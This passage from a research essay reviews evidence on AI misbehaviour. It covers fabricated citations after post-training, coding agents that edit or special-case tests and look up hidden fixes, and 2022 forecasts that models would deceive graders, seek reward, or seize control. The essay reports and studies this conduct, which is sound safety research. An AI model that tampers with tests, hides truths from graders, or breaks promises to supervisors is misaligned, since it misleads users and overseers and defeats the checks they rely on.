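| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 76% | 3% → 49% | 62% → 63% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 21% → 80% | 9% → 53% | 44% → 65% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 19% → 84% | 9% → 41% | 48% → 48% |

In two of the three model families, answers with citations were about as likely to include a fabricated one before post-training as after. The base models appeared more honest mainly because they seldom cited anything. Both explanations can account for this. Rewarding answers that look sourced would teach a model to cite more often, and if it can't recall more real sources, it will also fabricate more citations.

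Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of fabrication the most, by about 20 to 31 percentage points. Preference training added 12 to 16 points, and the last stage changed the rate by less than two. After fine-tuning, fabrication had reached about 70% of its level after preference training. In the comparable study of sycophancy, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, that figure was at least 92%, so preference training seems to matter more for fabricated citations than for sycophancy.

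The jump at fine-tuning also fits John Schulman's 2023 argument that training a model on example answers containing facts it doesn't know teaches it to make facts up. Under that explanation, the jump could happen even if training didn't reward answers for looking sourced.

### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Naboulsi had predicted that asking for citations would increase fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models, and it did, by a wide margin. The second pair of rows adds three checkpoints that Naboulsi tested later.

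| Checkpoints | Type | Question alone | Citations requested | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve | Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Twelve | Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Fifteen | Base | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Fifteen | Post-trained | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The difference between the two changes is 47.8 points on twelve checkpoints and 41.5 on fifteen. The three original base models mostly stopped citing when asked for sources, so the base models' improvement means less than it appears to. Naboulsi does not know why a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, with its rate rising from 48% to 72%.

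Post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers when asked only for a longer answer, 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations. So the extra room for citations in a longer answer does not fully explain the effect.

These figures include a correction to the registered procedure, which accepted any citation that a database lookup had matched. Naboulsi checked 20 of the matched citations by hand and found that 8 were fake. An AI judge with web search then re-examined 6,852 matched citations. Without the correction, the 47.8-point difference shrinks to 33.5 points and the 28-point difference to 13, but both remain well above the thresholds set in advance.

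### The prediction that failed

The main prediction, that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure questions, did not hold. Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by about 2.4 on well-known questions. The multiplier for obscure questions was 1.09 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), so there may be no difference.

Naboulsi also ran only 12 of the 23 registered checkpoints because of computing costs. That cut the statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, from 97.5% to 73%. Naboulsi saw the null result, then noticed the shortfall and added three of the missing checkpoints under a rule fixed before those three had produced any answers.

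This raised the power to 83%, or 69% under the stricter threshold that corrects for testing several hypotheses. The multiplier for obscure questions was 0.93 times that for well-known questions (0.86 to 1.01), a small difference in the opposite direction from the prediction. The second failure is therefore better evidence than the first that post-training does not disproportionately affect obscure questions.

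The result is weaker evidence against the general incentive explanation. An evaluator who never checks references would reward a fake one on any question, so a reward for looking sourced seems to imply that fabrication would rise broadly. To predict a concentrated rise, Naboulsi had to assume that training would also teach models where fabrication earns the most reward. Even if the prediction had succeeded, the result would have been ambiguous, because a model that learned to cite more but had memorized only famous works would also fabricate more about obscure ones.

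### A scorer that never checks

Naboulsi also tested whether a reward based on surface features could favor the post-trained models. A simple scorer rated answers by the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on Tulu answers, half of them from post-trained models, and then used it to compare answers from OLMo's base model and final release. It rated the final release higher 86% of the time.

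When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 52%, and nearly all those comparisons were ties. The scorer was therefore rewarding the number of citations, and there is little sign that convincing detail raised its scores.

This shows that a reward for citing would favor models that fabricate more. Naboulsi did not examine the rewards used to train these models, so the result doesn't show that such a reward shaped them. Tulu's preference data are public, so a researcher could count the citations in preferred and rejected answers.

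### "Possibly, but not proven"

Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. Post-training teaches models to do as they are asked, and a model that complies with a request for sources without being able to check them will invent some. The length comparison rules out verbosity as the whole explanation, but not instruction-following.

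The results with the prompt that permitted uncertainty fit the same reading. Across all twelve checkpoints, that prompt cut fabrication from 29% to 8% on obscure questions and from 55% to 14% on unanswerable ones.

To separate the effect of reward from that of compliance, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, for example by rewarding all citations in one run and only real ones in another. Naboulsi did not change any rewards. In the closest earlier work, Wen and colleagues (2024) did study training, and found that RLHF made models better at misleading human evaluators. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argues that problems in the experimental setup probably inflated those effects.

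In another experiment, a classifier trained on the smaller Tulu model's internal activations distinguished fake citations from real ones about 89% of the time. One trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The activations therefore carry some information about which citations are fake, but this does not establish that the model knows it is inventing them.

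The exact rates are uncertain because Naboulsi was the only person who labeled citations to check the AI judge. In one check, 48 of the 60 citations that the judge called fake were actually fake. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and Naboulsi did not run the registered tests on closed commercial models. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in systems such as Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, where stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references. Their sample was only 36 documents.

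### What the registration made visible

Fabrication on obscure questions rose by 52 points, which passed a registered check requiring a rise of at least 10. But the registration also required a steeper rise on obscure questions than on well-known ones, and that check failed. Someone explaining the results afterward could have presented the 52-point rise as a success and left out the comparison, and readers would not have known that the theory had also predicted a steeper rise on obscure questions.

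The registration also shows how easily a theory can become impossible to refute. In an early pilot with one commercial model, asking for length raised fabrication more than asking for citations did, the opposite of what Naboulsi expected. The original plan had no rule for a clear difference in that direction. Naboulsi's first draft of a new rule made the theory compatible with every possible result, much as Adler's was in Popper's story. Reviewers rejected the draft in two rounds of review. The final rule counted the theory as supported only if asking for citations raised fabrication by at least 5 points more than asking for length did, and as having failed if the gap was at least 5 points in the opposite direction. In the main experiment, asking for citations raised fabrication more than asking for length did, and the theory met the rule for support.

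Naboulsi recorded 14 amendments in all. Registration let readers see what had changed and which results Naboulsi already had at the time, but it did not prevent the smaller sample or the faulty database check.

### Other registered tests

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did change the training reward. They worked with small models that already gamed the tests on about a quarter of their attempts at programming and arithmetic tasks. A stricter check caught some of the cheating, and the reward penalized what was caught. Before each of 16 training runs, they calculated whether the reward would push the model toward or away from cheating, and predicted whether cheating would fall below 2% or stay at 10% or more.

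Thirteen predictions held, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds. This strongly supports using a reward to predict the direction of change when a model already shows the behavior. The size of the calculated push was a less reliable predictor. In a separate registered pilot, an auditing rule that scored better on the same calculation left more cheating than the rule it was meant to improve on. The researchers logged their predictions in their own version-control system, not a public registry.

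Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. Moon fixed the predictions in advance but did not register them publicly. Raising the confidence required for an answer from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but across twelve checkpoints of small open models, abstention fell by 0.8 points. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. These models responded far more to wording than to the stated scoring rule, which makes the instruction-following explanation of fake citations more plausible.

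Another of Moon's predictions held. On multiple-choice questions, models were more overconfident after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning, by 9.3 points.

### The five questions for fabricated citations

1. When did someone first publish the explanation? The general idea that training rewards whatever looks right to evaluators dates from 2017. Naboulsi registered the version for citations in May 2026.
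2. When did someone first report the behavior? Fake references from chatbots were well known by 2023. Naboulsi was predicting how fabrication would vary, not that it would occur.
3. How specific was the forecast? It gave the direction of each main comparison, the statistical tests and the minimum differences that would count.
4. Did the training objective carry the inference? Only in part. A reward for looking sourced implies more citations, but Naboulsi assumed that reward without measuring it. The prediction about obscure questions needed a further assumption.
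5. What result would have counted against the explanation? Naboulsi said in advance that an equally steep rise on well-known and obscure questions would count against the targeted version, and that is roughly what happened. A training run that rewarded citations without increasing fabrication would count against the general version.

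## Coding agents that game their tests

Naboulsi had to assume that models were rewarded for looking sourced, but anyone with the test files can see what a coding model is rewarded for. Programmers had seen automatic methods exploit such tests long before language models could write useful code.

### Repairs that removed the feature

In 1998 Robert Feldt described an evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft that found an error in its physics simulator. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts that the algorithm applied a force so large that the simulator's number overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score.

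GenProg, a tool for repairing faulty software, ran into the same problem with ordinary program tests. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* in 2009. It starts with a faulty program, several tests that the program passes and one that it fails because of the bug. It makes altered copies by deleting, inserting and swapping statements, runs the tests on each copy, and breeds the next generation from the copies with the best scores:

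score = 1 × (ordinary tests passed) + 10 × (bug tests passed)

Their teaching example is a program for the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. It runs forever when the first number is zero, so the bug test asks for the divisor of 0 and 55. Written in Python, one altered copy amounts to this:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    return b

assert gcd(0, 55) == 55        # the bug test: passes
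assert gcd(1071, 1029) == 21   # an ordinary test: fails, returns 1029
```

If the bug test were the only test, this function would get full marks. With five ordinary tests added, the original program scores 5 and this one scores at least 10, although it no longer calculates anything. A correct repair and a function that hard-codes the six expected answers both score 15. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), makes the general point that it is always possible to construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but fails the full one.

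A search's chance of finding such a program depends on what code it can write. GenProg could reuse only statements already in the program, so it was poorly suited to hard-coding answers but could easily delete code. When Weimer and colleagues used it to close a security hole in a web server, and left out the test for users sending data to the server, it disabled that feature. With the test included, it closed the hole and kept the feature. They concluded in the same paper that the method removes functionality unless a test checks for it.

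Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes later cases and compares GenProg to a child who gets into the bathtub and then complains, "you didn't say I had to wash." In one case, the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg's repair always output nothing. In another, the tests compared a program's output with a file of trusted answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and output nothing.

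### How many repairs were real

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked whether these stories were rare accidents in a method that usually worked. They examined the published patches of GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, and built a fourth tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality.

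| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that really passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, occurred because some test scripts checked only whether the program exited without an error code and ignored its output. The second drop came from patches that passed the tests but were wrong. Of GenProg's 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to a deletion. Kali did at least as well as the other tools on both counts, so their more elaborate searches gave them no advantage on these defects.

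Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed its bad patches, and it found no patches. The extra tests stopped it from gaming the score but did not help it find correct patches, probably because its search space contained few of them.

Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the damage more precisely in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015. They collected 998 buggy student programs from six assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two separate sets of tests, one for the tool to build a patch with and one for the researchers to grade it. The median GenProg patch passed every test in the first set but only 75% of those in the second. Patches built with fewer tests did worse. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix it.

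The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than them. The students could not see the tests, but they knew how many their latest version passed, and their grades depended on that number. So both people and a crude evolutionary search can overfit when they optimize against tests, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the tests.

### The general forecasts

In June 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed reward hacking at length in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so closes its eyes. They also imagined an agent that finds a software bug in its reward function. They argued that, to the agent, the bug is part of how its environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other way to earn reward. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

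The paper mentions a precedent in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve a timekeeping circuit but produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. But the argument doesn't depend on this precedent. If the program that computes the reward has flaws, an optimizer strong enough to find them will gain by using them. The forecast is therefore objective-based, even though its authors knew of earlier cases.

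The lists of "specification gaming" that followed in 2018 were collections of examples, so a reader had to extrapolate from them to predict what a future coding model would do. Joel Lehman and many coauthors collected anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, including Weimer's stories of the empty sort and the deleted answer file. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, published a growing list of examples from evolution and reinforcement learning. The program-repair cases were a good basis for extrapolation because they already had code, tests and an optimizer, and lacked only a language model.

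The best-known statements from 2016 and 2018 did not say that language models trained on unit tests would special-case or alter them. Someone else may have said so before 2024, because it is a small inference from those statements. But not everyone expected it. According to Wang and colleagues, people often assume that rewards checked by a program resist hacking because they are objective in a way that human ratings are not, and anyone who assumed this would have predicted the opposite.

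### First reports from language models

In a deliberate demonstration in June 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on simple tasks that were easy to game, and some of the models went on to alter their own reward function in a harder task. Reports of similar behavior in models trained without such a curriculum followed within months, mostly in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks.

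OpenAI's system card for o1, published in September 2024, described a hacking exercise in which the target had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the setup of the test environment and used it to read the answer directly. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values that tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests. It attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues quote a user who complained that an assistant had "just casually deleted my test file".

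The following month, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model they had watched during reinforcement learning. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (Reiter, 2025) summarizes their finding that a model could score well on coding tasks by preventing the tests from running, so that none could fail. Because the behavior appeared while the model was earning reward from tests, it is stronger evidence for the incentive explanation than behavior found in a finished product.

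METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, published the first widely cited rates of reward hacking in June 2025. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of attempts by OpenAI's o3 at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. The rate was more than forty times higher on RE-Bench, even though the model and its training were the same. One possible reason is that models could see the scoring function in RE-Bench.

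### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Zhong and colleagues made honest success impossible, which avoided most of the difficulty auditors face in judging from transcripts which attempts were dishonest. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In some tasks they altered one expected answer, and in others they added a second test that contradicted the first, for example by requiring the same function call to return both 4 and 5. They told models to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any model that passed had broken the instructions.

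Each of the 103 short, self-contained problems and 349 tasks from real software projects came in two versions, one with a single altered answer and one with contradictory tests. With the altered answer, GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the short problems and 76% of the project tasks. With contradictory tests, it passed 54% of the project tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized particular test inputs, counted how often a test had called it, or made false comparisons return true. Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

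Small changes in the setup had large effects:

- **Wording.** On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest. On the project tasks, the wording mattered less, and a looser prompt raised its rate only from 54% to 66%.
- **A way out.** When models could flag a task for a person to look at, GPT-5's rate on the project tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
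- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

The loosest prompt told models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. A model that cannot do both has to break one of these instructions, so the 92% figure is not a rate of deliberate cheating. The rates under strict instructions are harder to excuse.

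Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier, though they had expected that harder tasks might lead to more cheating. They suggest that even cheating requires some understanding of a large program, and that on a hard task a model may run out of turns before it gains that understanding.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) describe a second benchmark, *EvilGenie*, which uses solvable problems and makes it easy to hard-code answers or edit tests. They found that a language model judge detected clear cases of gaming very well and that extra hidden tests added little. Hidden tests had been enough to expose GenProg's patches, but a capable model can solve a problem well enough to pass them and still tamper with the visible tests.

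### Rates in 2026

By 2026 much of the concern had shifted from altered tests to looked-up answers. Benchmark designers often build a task from a real project by winding the code back to just before someone fixed a bug. If the later history is still in the files, or the model has internet access, it can find the original fix. Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, audited 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests. Language models did the judging, and they counted a violation only if the transcript showed a specific shortcut, a deliberate choice to use it, and a bearing on the grade. These are the results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks:

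| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The rates rose steeply at both companies and then fell sharply. Part of the fall at Anthropic comes from how the rate is counted, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task, and failed tasks are left out of the comparison. But Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, so most of the fall remains when the two models are compared on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it apparently solved most of the tasks on which its predecessor had taken a shortcut.

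Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better training. They did not ensure that every model had access to the same project history and websites, so differences in the setup may explain some of the fall. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, no model's rate was above 13%, and Fable 5.1's was slightly higher than Fable 5's.

These figures also cannot extend the series that METR and Zhong and colleagues began, because they mostly measure a different behavior. A programmer who finds and uses someone else's existing fix for a bug has usually done good work. Doing so is cheating here only because the task was meant to test whether the model could work out the fix itself. Editing a test to hide a fault, by contrast, is wrong in nearly any setting.

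Models also look for answers when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave agents 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, after removing the later history and blocking the network. Nearly every model still tried to recover the original fix, mostly on the hardest tasks and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui tested Claude Opus 4.8 and several recent Chinese models. The results show that the behavior was still common in late 2026, but they do not contradict the low rates for the newest American models, because Gui tested no GPT models and neither version of Fable.

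Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. The models kept searching even where it could not help, which fits that view. But Gui did not train any models, and human programmers also search old versions of a project and write about doing so, so pretraining may have contributed.

Naboulsi notes that since August 2026 the benchmark operator Artificial Analysis has given a score of zero to Terminal-Bench attempts it judges to be reward hacking.

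### What the forecasts left out

Amodei and colleagues correctly predicted the kind of failure, and the lists of examples matched its form in some detail. A developer in 2023 could not have used either to predict which model would fail this way, when, or how often.

A rough calculation shows what a forecast of frequency would have needed. Suppose that on easy tasks a model solves 30% honestly and stumbles on a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and both earn the full reward. Shortcuts then make up about 3% of the rewarded attempts:

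1 / (30 + 1) ≈ 3%

On hard tasks, suppose the honest rate is 0.1% and the shortcut rate is still 1%:

1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 91%

The reward is the same in both cases, but training on the hard tasks mostly strengthens shortcuts. A forecaster would therefore have to know how hard the training tasks are for this model, how many of them have a flaw, and how often the model tries to exploit one. Luo and colleagues offer some evidence on how common flaws are, citing an audit of 1,968 benchmark tasks in which someone who had read only the task description could exploit 16%. Developers rarely publish the equivalent figure for their training tasks.

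The calculation also suggests why the behavior took so long to appear in language models. A model that cannot navigate a software project will not discover that it can edit the tests, so training cannot reinforce doing so. The forecasts of 2016 implied that more capable agents would hack more, which fits the rise up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they did not predict the fall that followed. Developers who notice a flaw can repair the tests or penalize the shortcut, so forecasting the rate of hacking partly requires forecasting what developers will do. Li and colleagues predicted the registered runs described above more successfully because they knew the reward, the model and its starting rate of cheating.

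The forecasts were also mostly about training, when a shortcut is rewarded. Users and benchmark operators encounter the model after training, when its actions no longer change its parameters. To predict that a model would delete a user's test file, a forecaster also had to assume that habits from training carry over to ordinary use. GenProg provided no evidence about this assumption, because it started each repair afresh and formed no habits.

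Perhaps the most surprising finding was that the models could describe which behavior was undesirable and why, and engaged in it anyway. METR pointed out in 2025 that reward hacking could therefore no longer be blamed on ignorance of what users want, as older cases could. GenProg had no idea of what its users wanted, and a cleaning robot that closes its eyes need not have any either. Zhong and colleagues instructed models in the prompt not to tailor code to faulty tests, and three leading models still did so on about half of the project tasks. This result is consistent with the objective, because a reward that doesn't depend on users' intentions gives a model no reason to act on its knowledge of them. But the same reward is also consistent with a model that knows what users want and respects it, as GPT-5 mostly did once it could flag a task for a person. Whether a model that games its tests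 is pursuing reward as such is a separate dispute.

### The five questions for test-gaming

1. When did someone first publish the explanation? Weimer and colleagues explained in 2009 that automatic repair removes whatever the tests do not guard. Amodei and colleagues gave the general version for reinforcement learning in June 2016.
2. When did someone first report the behavior? Feldt reported an evolved program that exploited its simulator in 1998, and GenProg gamed program tests from 2009. Reports of language models doing so outside deliberate demonstrations date from September 2024 for exploiting a test environment and from February 2025 for special-casing and altering tests.
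3. How specific was the forecast? The 2016 forecast described the kind of failure, and the 2018 lists included close precedents with code and tests. Neither gave a date, a rate or a type of model, or anticipated models that could explain why users would object.
4. Did the training objective carry the inference? Yes, for the claim that wrong programs can earn full reward and that a strong enough optimizer will find some of them. The lists relied on precedent. Rates, and behavior after training, depend on the tasks, the model's abilities and the wording of the prompt.
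5. What result would have counted against the explanation? If models trained for a long time on flawed tests had never exploited them, or if models that had never trained on tests had gamed them just as often, the explanation would have been in trouble. The 2016 forecast set no deadline, so the eight years before the first reports in language models could not refute it.

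## Rival forecasts about whether models come to seek reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which is acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A coding model that edits its tests may be seeking reward in this sense, or it may only be repeating a trick that earned reward in training. A model that always adds a line telling the test program to skip difficult tests is hacking its reward, but it may do so without any belief that a grader exists. A reward-seeking model may do honest work as long as it believes that honest work will be rewarded.

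In 2022, AI safety researchers considering the same kind of training disagreed about whether it would produce models that seek reward. Models at the time were too weak to test which forecast was right.

### Playing the training game

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), went well beyond her 2021 sketch of "sycophants". She imagined a company that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, from math puzzles to business advice, with people judging much of the work. She assumed that this training succeeds, so that Alex can do scientific research and make creative plans. Her argument then has four steps:

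1. Alex comes to understand its own training. It can read about machine learning and do research in the field, and people's ratings show it what they like. Cotra compared it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades.
2. As in her 2021 argument, the graders make mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth orbits the sun, it would have earned more reward by hiding the discovery.
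3. Because deceiving the graders sometimes pays better than honesty, training pushes Alex to look as good as possible and to disregard what people want whenever the two conflict. Cotra called this "playing the training game".
4. Simple fixes change the best strategy but leave the incentive in place. If the company hires better-informed graders, Alex gains by learning what those graders miss. Honesty could at best tie, and only if training never gave Alex a recognizable chance to gain by lying.

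She then argued that once many copies of Alex were working and people could no longer follow what the copies did, seizing control would become the surest way to keep the reward high.

Cotra found it "very plausible" that Alex would have motives other than reward. She compared it to humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. She thought a model with other motives would still play the training game, because one that played it less well would score lower and training would change it. So her forecast about behavior during training does not depend on what the model ultimately wants.

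Ngo and colleagues discussed a similar danger, situationally aware reward hacking, in which a model uses its knowledge of how people evaluate it to decide when misbehavior will be rewarded. The first version of their paper dates from August 2022. They have since revised it, so only the forecasts in that first version can be given that date.

### Reward as a trainer of habits

The same year, a researcher who had written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory countered that reward would not usually become a model's main goal, because reinforcement learning makes whatever computation led to a reward more likely in similar situations. The model need not represent the reward for this to happen.

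Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. As the robot works, it processes the trash, its gripper and the can, so training strengthens routines for spotting trash and picking it up. Training would strengthen a routine for seeking button presses only if the robot were already acting on thoughts about the button. Blue walls in the room would also accompany every reward, but nobody expects the robot to start pursuing blue walls.

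The critic did not think that models would come to want reward just because training selects for high reward. Training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes with reward, such as the trash being put away. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue it for its own sake. In a video game example that Højmark and colleagues mention, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

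The critic added that a robot that already cared about tidying would have a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would train the robot to want button presses instead. The critic expected trained systems to have a weak interest in reward, but not to be motivated mainly by it.

Both sides used the comparison with evolution and allowed for a model whose motives differ from its reward, but they disagreed about what such a model would do. Cotra thought a capable one would behave as though it wanted reward as long as people controlled its training. The critic thought habits built by training would guide the model's behavior directly, but acknowledged not having analyzed models that, like chatbots, are pretrained before reinforcement learning.

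### What each side would have counted as failure

Cotra thought that few experiments possible in 2022 could change her mind much, because the models of the time understood too little about their own situation to play the training game. In the report's *Appendices*, she described the kind of result that would change it. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, choose a reward that favors using it, and predict that the trained model will do something else specific instead. For example, they might reward a model for approaching red objects and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones. They would have to make correct predictions like this many times and in different domains.

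This test is demanding, and it puts the burden of proof on the other side. Cotra also pointed out that good behavior would not settle the question. If developers train out bad behavior and stop seeing it, an optimist will conclude that the training worked, but a model that had learned to anticipate their tests would look the same.

The critic's original argument came with no test either, but in a later essay the critic proposed one and predicted that no published result would meet it. The result would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so. When the model could either get more reward without finishing the task or finish the task without getting more reward, it would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by rewriting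 the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

The two tests barely overlap. A model that works out what its grader likes and supplies it, even against the user's wishes, would fit Cotra's forecast, but it would refute the critic only if it also interfered with the grading.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

By 2026 several leading models had reasoned explicitly about their graders during training. In one case, a late version of OpenAI's o3 received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

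Such reasoning is suggestive but hard to use as a measurement, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or write it down and then do something else. It may also suspect that a claim in its prompt is a trick. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented a false claim as fact.

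One set of documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. If a model then uses more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them, or it may have picked up the habit from reading about them so often. To separate these possibilities, the team gave the grader an opponent. In one copy of the model, the documents said that the grader rewards comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In a second copy, they said the reverse. The measure is:

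grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them and the leadership doesn't − share of comprehensions when the leadership likes them and the grader doesn't

If the model uses comprehensions 70% of the time in the first copy and 30% in the second, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows its leadership has a negative gap. A model that ignores both uses comprehensions equally often in each copy, so its gap is zero however often that is. The team also set the grader against users and against an invented European law, and these other authorities against one another.

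They applied the method to versions saved at several points in one o3 training run for capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over three choices of coding style, tended to grow from early versions to late ones. The gaps stayed small and changed less when the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another. Those gaps should also have grown if later versions had simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents.

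The team then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then cannot finish the task without it. The invented documents said either that the grader rewards finishing by any means and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
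|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the earlier version's on the grader's apparent preferences, but a developer who tested only the last condition would conclude that the late version was more trustworthy. The team saw the same pattern when a model could avoid penalties by falsifying reports to a regulator.

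### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they had reason to expect, since nobody knows in advance how much a real model seeks reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two open models to hack their rewards. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. In Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had absorbed the hacking less thoroughly, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Højmark's team also trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time, although the gaps were smaller for the copy that deferred to users.

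The ordinary gpt-oss-120b is a released model with safety training, so its 33-point gap suggests that such training does not always remove the tendency. But the measurement doesn't show why a model sides with its grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal. A model that aims only to complete its task, and treats the grader's preferences as the standard for completion, could also produce a gap.

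The trend in o3 may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce it by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, but the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo differs from o3 in too many ways to show why the results differed. The result still counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

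Anthropic reported that a monitor that reads the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, its researchers suppressed the internal representations of grader awareness and found that some rewarded behaviors became rarer. Most of these behaviors were habits of style and presentation, and the representations were less active in ordinary use than in training. A model can also be aware of a grader without obeying it, so these findings are weaker evidence for Cotra's forecast than the o3 results.

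In another 2026 study, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Qi and colleagues (not the team that audited GenProg's patches) trained a model on 80 exploitable environments. They described the resulting model as seeking reward on the episode, meaning its current task. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking when cheating is often rewarded. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where developers try to remove exploitable flaws.

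### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

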